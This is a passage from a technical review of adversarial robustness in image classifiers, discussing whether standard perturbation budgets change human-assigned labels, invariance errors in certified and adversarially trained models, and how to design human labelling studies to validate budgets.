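The standard MNIST budget of 0.3 is therefore too large for about a fifth of test digits. The actual share with ε*(x) ≤ ε could be higher, because the attack gives only a lower bound. With a share this large, an ordinary benchmark could rank a worse model above a better one.

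The hand-made images show how much an automated search can miss. At a budget of 0.4, the attack found a label change for 37% of digits, while a person with an image editor found one for 88%. At 0.3, the person did only slightly better than the attack. If the hand-made images come close to the best possible, most digits have an ε*(x) between 0.3 and 0.4. Contrast may explain why the person succeeded so much more often at 0.4. With a budget of 0.3, a stroke that should disappear stays at least 0.4 brighter than a new one, but with a budget of 0.4 the difference can fall to 0.2.

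These results weaken the usual argument for 0.3, which is that treating pixels above 0.5 as white and the rest as black recovers the original digit. This thresholding also recovers the original at 0.4, and for the digits people relabelled. Jacobsen and colleagues constructed an example in which an unmodified 1 and an altered image that people read as a 4 become identical after thresholding. A classifier that thresholds its input is very robust by the standard test but classifies both as a 1. Thresholding can recover the original digit even when the correct label has changed, because people define the label and don't threshold the image first.

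The published counts are inconsistent. For ℓ0, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without a consensus, which adds up to 107 images out of 100. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48, 34 and 18, which add up to 100, but its table gives 55% for new labels. For ℓ∞ at 0.3, the text gives 14 changed labels and the table 21%. The tables may count every image for which a new label was the most common answer, even without 70% agreement, since both papers use that rule when they test models. In that case, the success rates at 70% agreement are 48% and 14%, and some of the doubt about a budget of 0.3 would come from ambiguous digits rather than clear changes of label.

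### A correct proof about the wrong label

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, a way of training networks so that their robustness can be certified. Certification starts from the lowest and highest value each pixel can take within the budget, then bounds the values in each layer in turn, up to the output. If these bounds guarantee that the correct class outscores every other class, no perturbation within the budget can change the network's answer. The bounds are very loose for an untrained network, so CROWN-IBP adds a tighter bound early in training.

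The verified error is the share of test images for which the proof fails. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, it was between 12.06% and 12.74%, depending on the training schedule, so certified robust accuracy was at least 87%.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the published model on their 100 automated images at the same budget. It returned the original label for 96% of them, but its label matched people's for only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made images, its label matched people's 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

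The proof correctly guarantees that the model's answer stays the same, but people may label the perturbed image differently. If the certificate covers an image of a 3, the model must answer "3" for every image within 0.4 of it. If people read one of those images as a 5, the model must be wrong about it, and an attacker knows this without running the model. The 63% is unsurprising because people kept the original label on roughly that share of the images.

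A certificate can put a lower limit on the exact-in-the-ball risk. Suppose a share c of test images has a certificate at ε, and a share s has a label change within ε. Then at least c + s − 1 of the images have both, and the model errs somewhere in the ball around each of them. With c = 0.87 and s = 0.88, the estimate from the hand-made images, the risk is at least 75%. Better certified training at this budget would raise c and therefore raise the lower limit.

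### Trading one kind of error for the other

Tramèr and colleagues also tested models without certificates. In the table below, "robust accuracy" is the usual score against the original labels. "Agreement" is the share of successfully relabelled images on which the model gives the new, human label.

| Model | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ at 0.3 | Agreement, ℓ∞ at 0.3 | Robust accuracy, ℓ0 at 25 pixels | Agreement, ℓ0 |
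|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 33% | 0% | 80% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| Binary-ABS, which thresholds pixels | 77% | 0% | 63% | 47% |
| ℓ0-sparse, a defence for ℓ0 | 8% | 19% | 45% | 38% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 at 2 | 1% | 5% | 40% | 27% |

The two models with high ℓ∞ robust accuracy disagreed with people on every relabelled ℓ∞ image. For ℓ0 perturbations, the undefended network had the lowest robust accuracy and by far the highest agreement with people.

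The ℓ∞ comparison uses only about 21 images, so 33% is about seven images. The result also depends on the choice of undefended network. In the 2019 paper, the undefended network agreed with people on 0% of the ℓ∞ images and 54% of the ℓ0 images, which was no better than some of the defended models.

A second experiment gives better evidence because it varies only the training. Tramèr and colleagues trained the same network at ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the budget grew. The loss of agreement also extended to larger perturbations than the gain in robustness. Training at 0.2 gave almost no robustness beyond 0.2, with only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, yet the same network agreed with people less often than an undefended one on relabelled images at 0.3 and 0.4. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 showed some of this extra invariance.

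Their claim of a "fundamental" trade-off is partly logical and partly empirical. The logical part is that no budget can rule out both kinds of error at an image where the norm does not match people's labels. The empirical part is the finding, based here on one dataset, that training within a safe budget makes a model too invariant outside it. A classifier that always agreed with people would make neither kind of error, so the conflict comes from using norm balls as a substitute for the label.

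Jacobsen and colleagues use a geometric example to show why a tester should look for both errors. The task is to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. The classifier measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the coordinates, and it is still almost perfect on random test points.

An attacker can take a point on the outer sphere, shrink its 490 visible coordinates and enlarge its 10 hidden ones so that it stays on that sphere. The classifier now places the point on the inner sphere, which is a sensitivity error. Starting from the inner sphere, the attacker can enlarge only the hidden coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere. The true label changes but the classifier's answer stays the same, which is an invariance error. Neither attack works from the other sphere, so a tester who looked only for sensitivity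 errors would find none on the inner sphere and miss the invariance errors there.

### Overly robust features

A model can ignore changes that turn a 3 into a 5 and still classify ordinary test digits well. This is possible partly because MNIST digits are far apart in ℓ∞, so balls of radius 0.4 around differently labelled digits rarely overlap and a network can fit them all. Because the certified model also succeeds on digits it never saw in training, Tramèr and colleagues conclude that MNIST must contain overly robust features, which predict the label and survive large perturbations but are not what people use to read a digit. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one-half predicts the class 8 fairly well in MNIST, although presumably not in handwriting generally.

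They formalize this with a small model. Let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability. An input has these features:

- x₁ = z/2
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise
- x₃ to x_{d+2}, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k

People label the input by the sign of x₁. In the world at large k is big, for example 100, and x₂ matches the label only 50.5% of the time. Datasets are tidier than the world because their makers centre the digits and discard strange examples. The model represents this with k = 1 + α for a small α. With α = 0.02, x₂ matches the label 99% of the time. (The full model also has a few wrong labels, which the figures below leave out.)

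| Classifier | Accuracy in the dataset | Accuracy in the world | Robust accuracy in the dataset, ε = 0.49 | Robust accuracy in the dataset, ε = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₁ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Sign of x₂ | 99% | 50.5% | 99% | 99% |

An attacker can reverse the sign of x₁ with a change just over 0.5, and this also reverses the true label. Reversing the sign of x₂ takes a change of more than 1. At a budget of 0.99, the standard test therefore gives 0% to the classifier that always agrees with people and 99% to one that is little better than chance outside the dataset. At a budget of 0.49, which is below the 0.5 needed to change the true label, the test ranks them correctly.

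The remaining d features produce the familiar sensitivity errors. The most accurate classifier for the dataset gives weight to all of them, so an attacker can change its answer by shifting each one by an amount proportional to 1/√d.

If people know that some features should not matter, they can randomize those features in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST by letting the training attack rotate and shift each digit slightly before adding ℓ∞ noise. These models agreed with people more often on relabelled images at a budget of 0.4. They also became harder to train as the budget grew, as one would expect if larger budgets required them to give wrong answers. But models trained this way at large budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

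### Labels from the attack and labels from people

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found that automatically labelling the attack's images with the class it was moving towards often gave the wrong label. They asked ten people to label 500 of these images and took the most common answer for each. They then retrained MNIST networks on images with either the automatic or the human labels.

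| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ at 0.3 | Agreement with people on hand-made images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Then retrained with automatic labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Then retrained with human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial training | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary training, then both kinds of example together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

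The network lost nearly all its accuracy on ordinary digits with automatic labels but kept most of it with human labels, although its agreement with people on the hand-made images did not improve. The trade-off also appears in the table, where adversarial training reduced that agreement from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on PGD examples and human-labelled invariance examples together recovered more than half of that drop but lowered robust accuracy by about ten points. The results fluctuated a lot during training and come from 100 test images of each kind, so the exact trade-off is uncertain.

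Newer methods can produce ambiguous digits in much larger numbers. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to create digits that lie between two classes for a neural network. People first judged whether such pictures were digits at all, and a model trained on their answers steered the generator away from meaningless shapes. In the main experiment, 246 people labelled 19,952 images in 123,000 trials, about six answers per image. This is a good way to find images on which people disagree, but it does not test a budget directly, because the generated digits need not be close to any particular test image.

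### Images that people can no longer read

Some perturbations leave nothing that people can recognize, yet the model still gives the original label. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, searched for such images by reversing the usual constraint. The perturbation must be at least a given size, and the model must keep its answer:

‖x′ − x‖₂ > ε and f(x′) = y

The attack lowers the model's loss at each step and pushes the image back out whenever it comes too close to the original. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network gave the original label at every perturbation size tested, with nearly full confidence. In a pilot study, five people labelled the same images and were allowed to answer "cannot tell".

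| ℓ2 size of the change | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 85% | 88% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| "Cannot tell" | 7% | 6% | 0% | 11% | 37% | 78% | 83% |

Each figure for an altered image is based on only 12 to 23 answers, but the overall decline is clear. People did equally badly on random noise of the largest sizes, so the network's confidence is stranger than their failure. Adversarial training did not help, since a network with 45% robust accuracy under PGD still labelled all of these images confidently. On MNIST, the digits seem to stay mostly readable, judging by a second network that still classified 94% of them correctly.

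The pilot gives no reason to lower the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. Neither budget allows an ℓ2 change larger than 1.74, and people were as accurate at 2.5 as on unmodified images. The images also don't change ε*(x), because people don't assign them a new class. They matter for a tester who wants the model to decline when there is nothing to recognize. Detectors based on the model's confidence flagged none of them. A detector based on the network's internal activations flagged all of them, but flagged none once the attack took it into account.

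Salvatore and colleagues estimated how much of the input space a model assigns confidently to one class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the model gave the class a probability above 90%, then repeated this to collect many images. To measure how varied the images were, they used the participation ratio,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ are the variances of the images along their principal directions. The ratio is 1 if the images vary along a single line, and 3,072 if CIFAR-10 images vary equally in every direction. For a standard network it was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. For the most robust networks it was about 250. Nearly all the collected images looked like noise to people. A few recognizable horses, dogs and deer appeared in the most robust networks, in the classes with the lowest ratios.

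The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between people and models. The search starts from noise and stops as soon as the model is confident, so if a small change is enough, the collected images stay almost as varied as the noise. Real photographs of dogs are also a narrow sample of the images people would call a dog, which include drawings and grainy pictures. But a standard network confidently labels a huge variety of noise, and across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower ratios.

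This result is compatible with the trade-off on MNIST, where robust training made models too invariant, because the two findings concern different images. Adversarial training seems to reduce the amount of noise that a model classifies as a dog, but it also makes the model keep the same label for images close to a real digit after people have changed theirs.

### How far the digit results carry over

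MNIST is an unusual dataset, and its standard ℓ∞ budget is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget, so the rates of 21% and 88% can't be used to estimate the corresponding rates for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained strongly robust models. They expected the same trade-off to appear on other datasets once such models existed for them. CIFAR-10 is now much closer to that point, since its best model has 75% robust accuracy.

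Some CIFAR-10 defences targeted a budget of 32/255, although earlier work had reliably fooled human labellers with perturbations of 25/255. A budget of 25/255 is slightly below the 27/255 that the distance between classes would allow, but about three times the usual 8/255.

Photographs need a different search method, because the nearest picture of another class usually looks nothing like the original. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared several methods on photographs from nine animal classes of ImageNet. Participants saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine classes. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, moving a photograph towards a picture of another class had no effect on their answers, and perturbations computed from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

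Perturbations computed from an adversarially trained network were far more effective. At the same budget, people chose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. When the perturbations were designed to produce a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. The targeted result is stronger evidence that the label changed, because people had no "cannot tell" option and some of the 90% may have been guesses. Viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

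An ℓ2 budget of 30, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph, changes each value by about 20/255, five times the usual ImageNet budget. The experiment therefore does not show that labels change within the usual budget, but it shows that a tester could run the MNIST attack on photographs, find no label changes and wrongly conclude that a budget of 30 was safe. For photographs, the search should use the gradients of a robust model. The network that worked best was trained at an ℓ2 budget of only 3, so the model does not need to be robust at the budget being tested.

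## Asking people to label perturbed images

A search can find suspicious images within a budget, but people have to decide whether the correct label of any of them has changed. The tester wants to know what share of test images people would label differently after a perturbation of at most ε. Many human studies instead measure, for example, whether people notice the perturbation. Even when a study measures this share, the result depends heavily on which network produced the perturbed images.

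### Noticing a change and naming the object

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people photographs of birds and asked whether each one was perturbed. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions: the original and attacks at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People missed nearly all the smallest perturbations but noticed most at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka suggest that attacks at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful.

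A noticing rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate on unmodified pictures. Four out of five pictures in this study were perturbed, so a viewer who always answered "perturbed" would have been right 80% of the time. The low noticing rate at 1/255 shows that people did not do this. But they had seen an example at 8/255 beforehand and saw several versions of the same bird, which probably made the noise easier to spot.

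A smaller study found people less sensitive to perturbations. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) asked volunteers to pick the perturbed picture in each pair of face photographs, with 30 pairs at each budget. At 4/255, they did no better than chance. The two studies used different attacks, tasks and pictures, so they do not establish a general limit on what people can see.

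Neither study asked people what the pictures showed. Someone who notices grain on a photograph of a sparrow will normally still call it a sparrow. So the 80% figure is good evidence that 8/255 is often visible, but not that it changes the labels people give.

People can name objects correctly even when images are changed very obviously. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) covered photographs with geometric patterns of increasing opacity and put no limit on the size of the change. Six people chose among ten classes with no time limit, and their average accuracy stayed above 93% even when the pattern hid much of the picture. Several networks did much worse at every opacity, even the lowest.

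*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for human studies of adversarial images, defines label preservation and imperceptibility separately. An attack preserves the label if the most common human answer is the same for the original and the altered image. It is imperceptible if people rate altered images as about as likely to be real as unaltered ones. The benchmark measured imperceptibility by asking 346 people to rate images from six attacks that recolour ImageNet photographs or alter them with an image generator. None of the six was imperceptible. A tester who wants to know whether a budget preserves the label can reuse much of the protocol, but has to ask people to name what an image shows instead of rating how likely it is to be real.

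### The answers people can choose from

In a free-choice study, people type what they see. Nobody suggests an answer, but the tester must decide whether "puppy" or "animal" counts as "dog". Forced choice from a fixed list is easier to score, but the list can change the result.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people often agree with networks about images that look meaningless, such as abstract patterns that a network confidently classifies as objects. In an experiment with 48 possible answers, about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that a participant could count as agreeing after matching the network on only two of 48 images. By this measure, 45% of blindfolded people would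 count as agreeing. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% by chance.

Dujmović and colleagues then showed people ten of these patterns, each with the network's label and three alternatives as possible answers. When the alternatives were chosen at random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When all three alternatives shared some visual feature with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected by chance. For example, one pattern contained a bright orange curve that the network called a volcano. People can reach that answer by elimination unless the alternatives are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

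A budget study should let people choose from every class in the dataset, or at least the ones they are most likely to confuse with the original. This is easy for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include many dog breeds that most people cannot name. Gaziv and colleagues dealt with this by using nine broad animal classes. But if a perturbation turns one breed into another, the ImageNet label changes while people correctly answer "dog" both times. A study with broad classes can therefore underestimate how often labels change on the full benchmark.

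The list of answers should also include "cannot tell". Without it, a person who sees only noise has to guess, and with ten classes a random guess differs from the original label 90% of the time. The tester would then count an unreadable image as a change of label. Borji's pilot study offered this answer. The tester should report unreadable images separately, because they do not affect ε*(x).

### Viewing time and image size

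In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people ImageNet photographs for a deliberately short time, 63 or 71 milliseconds. A rapid series of random black-and-white patterns followed each photograph to interrupt visual processing. People then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. With so little time, they made mistakes even on unmodified photographs, so a small additional effect from the perturbation would show up in their error rate.

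Elsayed and colleagues used perturbations with an ℓ∞ size of 32/255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, to try to make ten networks at once give the other class. Each network had an extra layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. For comparison, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This kept the amount and texture of the noise but meant it no longer lined up with the picture. The upside-down perturbations changed the answers of two separate test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

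People made more errors with the real perturbation than with the upside-down one. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, but only borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). In another test, neither of the two answers was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attack's target class more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than make the picture harder to see.

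Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reported an experiment of the same design and size. The attack raised the error rate by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down perturbation. They repeated the test on cats and dogs with 50 other people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the control, so extra time did not remove the effect completely. They suspect that a perturbation this large sometimes hides the parts of the picture that people need. They also note that a choice between two classes cannot show whether people saw a third.

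Their main experiments used smaller perturbations, from 2/255 to 16/255, and let people look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, people saw two versions of the same picture, perturbed towards different classes, and chose which looked more like a given class. The class could be unrelated to the picture, as when people chose which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. At 2/255, people chose the version perturbed towards the given class 52% of the time, a small but statistically reliable bias. A network that had not been used to make the images chose that version 85.3% of the time.

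This bias is much weaker than a change of label. When people had to name the object in a single picture, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255. The pairwise question is useful for studying vision because it detects slight shifts in what people see, but a tester who used it to set a budget would reject almost every budget.

Unlimited viewing time is the natural default for a budget study because dataset annotators can normally look at a picture for as long as they need. If the tester limits the time, people must see the unmodified pictures under the same limit.

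Image size matters because a tiny thumbnail can hide both the object and the noise. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) showed each picture at its original size, double size and four times the size. Elsayed and colleagues also controlled the viewing distance, so each picture always covered about 14 degrees of the visual field. Gaziv and colleagues' pictures covered about 6 degrees. Researchers running an online study cannot fix the distance to the screen as precisely, but they can keep the displayed size constant and report it.

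### Choosing labellers and checking their answers

The labellers have to know the classes. Redgrave and Czajka's dataset has 200 bird species, so a study that asked people to name the species would need people who know birds, although anyone can say whether a photograph looks grainy.

Online studies also attract people who are inattentive or unable to do the task. Fazlija and colleagues screen participants with a colour-vision test and a short comprehension test. In the main task they include three pictures so heavily corrupted that nobody paying attention could rate them as real, and three pictures with a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Of the 128 people invited to their first experiment, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension test, 5 failed the attention checks and 16 dropped out or had technical problems, which left 74.

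A study that asks people to label images should screen participants using images whose label nobody doubts. Removing everyone who disagrees with the dataset on difficult images would leave a group that agrees with the dataset more than people in general do.

Even careful people make mistakes on unmodified images. Sharif and colleagues' participants misnamed 5% of unmodified MNIST digits and 7% to 9% of unmodified CIFAR-10 photographs. Without people's labels for the unmodified images, a tester would blame the perturbation for all such errors. It is best to have a separate group label the unmodified version of every test image, because someone who has seen the clear picture may remember the answer. Labeling the unmodified images also catches those whose dataset label was wrong.

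Random slips add further errors. Someone who presses a random button on 5% of trials, with nine classes to choose from, will get about 4.4% of all trials wrong even if every picture is clear. Gaziv and colleagues measured each person's rate of slips by mixing in pictures of a plain blue circle or triangle, then corrected that person's results for it.

### From several answers to one label

Several people label each image, and the tester needs a rule for combining their answers. The simplest rule is to take the most common answer. Tramèr and colleagues used a stricter rule for altered digits, requiring 70% agreement.

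A threshold protects well against random guessing. If ten people guess independently among ten classes, the chance that seven or more pick the same class is below 1 in 10,000. Under the most-common-answer rule, about 55% of such images would get a label and the rest would end in a tie. Nine in ten of those labels would differ from the original. Real guesses are less random, since people who see an orange curve may all think of the same few objects, so a "cannot tell" option is still necessary.

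The number of people who label each image also matters. Suppose a picture of a dog is altered so that half the population would call it a cat and half would still call it a dog. If the label counts as changed when at least 70% of labellers say "cat", the chance of a changed label is 17% with ten labellers and 6% with twenty. If 80% of the population would call it a cat, ten labellers detect the change 88% of the time and twenty detect it 91% of the time.

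The tester should report results image by image, because an average over all answers does not show how many images' labels have changed. An average accuracy of 57% on attacked images could mean that everyone names the same 57% of the images correctly and misnames the rest, so 43% of the labels have changed. It could also mean that 57% of people name each image correctly, so the majority label has not changed on any image. Gaziv and colleagues guaranteed only two labellers per image, which is enough to estimate an average but not to decide the label of a particular image.

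### Which attacked images to show

Two attacks can have the same budget and target the same network but affect people very differently. Sharif and colleagues tested this with 399 people, who each labeled 25 images by choosing from ten classes. One group saw unmodified images, a second saw images perturbed to mislead only the network, and a third saw images perturbed to mislead people as well. All the attacks targeted Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks.

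For MNIST, a researcher altered the third group's digits by hand and tried to change as few pixels as possible. For CIFAR-10, both attacks used the network's gradients, but one kept the structural similarity (SSIM) to the original image high and the other kept it low.

| Images and size of change | Accuracy on unmodified images | Accuracy, attack on the network only | Accuracy, attack on people too |
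|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, about 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

On MNIST, altering the digits clearly changed the labels people gave them. No altered digit kept its original label by majority vote, and people were nearly as confident about altered digits (4.19 on a five-point scale) as about unmodified ones (4.47).

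On CIFAR-10, people's confidence fell from well above 4 to about 3, and they had no "cannot tell" option, so many of the wrong answers may have been guesses about unclear pictures. The budgets were also large. An ℓ2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual budget, and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the usual one. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits. Still, their experiment shows that a tester who tried only the first kind of attack would have badly underestimated how much an ℓ2 budget of 6 allows.

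The choice of network used to generate the perturbations can matter as much as the choice of attack. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment at an ℓ2 budget of 30, perturbations generated with an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of people's answers, while those from an ordinary network changed almost none. Random noise of the same size also leaves people's answers stable, so a test that used only noise or an ordinary network would miss that this budget is unsafe.

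This is partly because an attack uses whatever weakness it finds first. Suppose the budget around a picture of a bird allows both a faint noise pattern that fools an ordinary network and a change that makes the bird look like a ship. An attack on the ordinary network will usually find the noise, and people will still see a bird. If a network has been trained to ignore such noise, the attack can succeed only by changing something the network still relies on, and people are more likely to rely on that too.

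Helland and VanHoudnos, in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, explain why adversarial training has this effect. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇L(x)

where ∇L(x) is the gradient, a list of how strongly the loss responds to each number in the image. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the worst perturbation moves every number by ε in the harmful direction, which adds ε‖∇L(x)‖₁, or ε times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. Adversarial training therefore roughly minimizes

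L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁

The first term trains the network to separate the classes. The second penalizes it for responding to any pixel, so training favors keeping only the responses that best distinguish the classes. An attack that follows the remaining gradient tends to draw recognizable features. Helland and VanHoudnos illustrate this by perturbing a CIFAR-10 image of a bird towards the class "ship". With an adversarially trained network, the image gradually came to look like a ship, but with an ordinary one it still looked like a noisy bird. They judged the images by eye, and the evidence from human participants comes from Gaziv and colleagues' results.

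Training a network with a larger budget does not always make it better at finding perturbations that change people's labels. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations generated with a network trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3 changed people's answers more efficiently than those generated with networks trained at 1 or 10. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as they changed robust networks' answers.

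They also ranked the networks by the smallest budget at which people chose the attack's target class more than 10% of the time. The network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 scored 9. Spread evenly over the image, an ℓ2 change of 9 is about 6/255 per pixel value, only 1.5 times the usual ImageNet budget. The score of 9 needs checking, because the same ranking gives other methods scores of 47 and 196 although the search supposedly stopped at 30.

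*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) found that perturbations from robust networks also reliably affected other models, whereas ℓ∞ perturbations in general mostly affected only the model they came from. But robust networks are imperfect substitutes for people (*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, 2026).

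The distance ε*(x) depends only on people, so the true safe budget is the same for every model, but the evidence about it depends on which models are attacked. Even if people keep the original label on every image from an attack on one network, they may change some labels on images from an attack on a more robust network within the same budget. A tester should therefore use images from several of the most robust networks available, aim some of the attacks at particular classes, and repeat the study when a clearly more robust model appears. Bartoldson and colleagues found their changed CIFAR-10 labels on images that a very robust model had misclassified.

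### How many images to test

Suppose people relabel a share r of attacked images. The chance of finding no relabelled image among n independently drawn ones is (1 − r)ⁿ. A study that finds none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any r for which this chance is below 0.05. The upper limit is therefore

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large. With 300 images, the limit is 0.99%.

| Images tested | Upper limit if no label changes | Upper limit if one label changes |
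|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

Zimmerli and colleagues used 25 images at each opacity. Even if all 25 had kept their labels, the study could not have ruled out label changes in as many as 11% of images.

In this calculation, n is the number of images, not answers. If ten people each label the same 30 images, the tester has 300 answers but only 30 independent images, and the limit is 9.5%. Five attacks on one photograph don't count as five independent images either.

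The images must also be a random sample of the test set. Fazlija and colleagues selected ImageNet photographs that contain a single object and were classified correctly by the attacked network. That selection is sensible for comparing how visible attacks are, but in a budget study it would leave out the ambiguous photographs whose labels change most easily.

The limit also holds only if the labellers detect every change. If they detect only 88%, as in the example with ten people and a 70% threshold, the limit for 300 images rises from 0.99% to about 1.1%. The limit covers only the kind of attack in the study. Even if that attack changes the labels of at most 1% of images, far more than 1% could have some other perturbation within the budget that changes their label.

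A study of 300 attacked images and their originals is affordable. If ten people label each attacked image and ten others label each original, the tester needs 6,000 answers. Sharif and colleagues' participants took about six minutes to label 25 pictures. At that pace, 240 people labeling 25 pictures each would work a total of 24 hours. At the £9 an hour that Fazlija and colleagues recommend, this costs £216, plus platform fees. If the same share of people dropped out as in their first experiment, the tester would have to invite about 415 people to end up with 240.

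A small study may miss a real difference between attacked and unmodified images, so finding no significant difference does not show that an attack is imperceptible. Fazlija and colleagues therefore use an equivalence test. They choose the largest acceptable difference in advance, 0.2 points on a scale from −2 to +2, and call an attack imperceptible only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction.

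Sharif and colleagues settled on 6 as a reasonable ℓ2 limit because people's accuracy was 93% on unmodified images and 89% on attacked ones, a difference that was not significant. That is weaker evidence than showing that the difference is acceptably small, and their other attack at the same distance lowered accuracy to 57%. A tester should set a maximum acceptable share of changed labels, such as 2%, and accept the budget only if the upper confidence limit for the share is below that maximum.

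### Whose judgement counts

Elsayed and colleagues reject the view that the correct label is whatever people answer, which would mean that people are never wrong and that every changed answer is a changed label. They define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, and they note that some questions, such as whether a number is prime, have a right answer that people may miss. For photographs, they took the human label of the original image as correct and assumed that their perturbations were too small to change it. Since people with unlimited time would generally still give that label, they concluded that the attack had fooled the viewers with limited time.

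This is a reasonable way to study how people see when hurried, but it cannot determine a perturbation budget because it assumes that the perturbation preserves the label. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that anyone who wants to show that unhurried people can be fooled will need a better source of truth than human labels.

A benchmark can avoid most of this dispute by using unhurried viewers as the oracle. A driver who misreads a road sign at a glance has made a mistake, and would normally correct it after a longer look. By this standard, most errors that hurried viewers make at 32/255 do not change the correct label.

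Haste explains Gaziv and colleagues' results less well, because somewhat longer viewing made little difference and people made few errors when they saw images perturbed using an ordinary network just as briefly. A test with unlimited viewing time and a "cannot tell" option would show how many of the 90% are real changes of label.

The other disagreement is whether the majority decides the label or each person does. Under the majority rule of Fazlija and colleagues, if 95% of people call a picture a cat before the attack and 55% do afterwards, its label hasn't changed. A classifier that still answers "cat" would count as right, even though almost half of the people would now disagree with it.

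Requiring every person to keep the original answer is far too strict, because people misname some unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, and a perturbation of 2/255 is enough to change a few answers when they are nearly undecided. A majority or 70% rule is more practical for setting a budget, as long as the tester also publishes the share of people who chose each answer. Others can then apply a stricter rule or compare a model's probabilities directly with those shares.

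## Training when some perturbations inside the budget change the label

People can label a few hundred perturbed images for a test, but adversarial training creates new perturbed images at every step and copies the original label onto each one. If the training budget is large enough to change the correct label of some images, the model learns from wrong labels.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog. After an attack at 16/255, the frog looks partly like a deer, but its training label is still "frog". The network also trains on ordinary photographs of deer, so it is trained to give similar pictures different labels.

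They judged the frog by eye, but label changes at 16/255 are plausible, because Bartoldson and colleagues found some even at 8/255.

### The cost of a larger training budget

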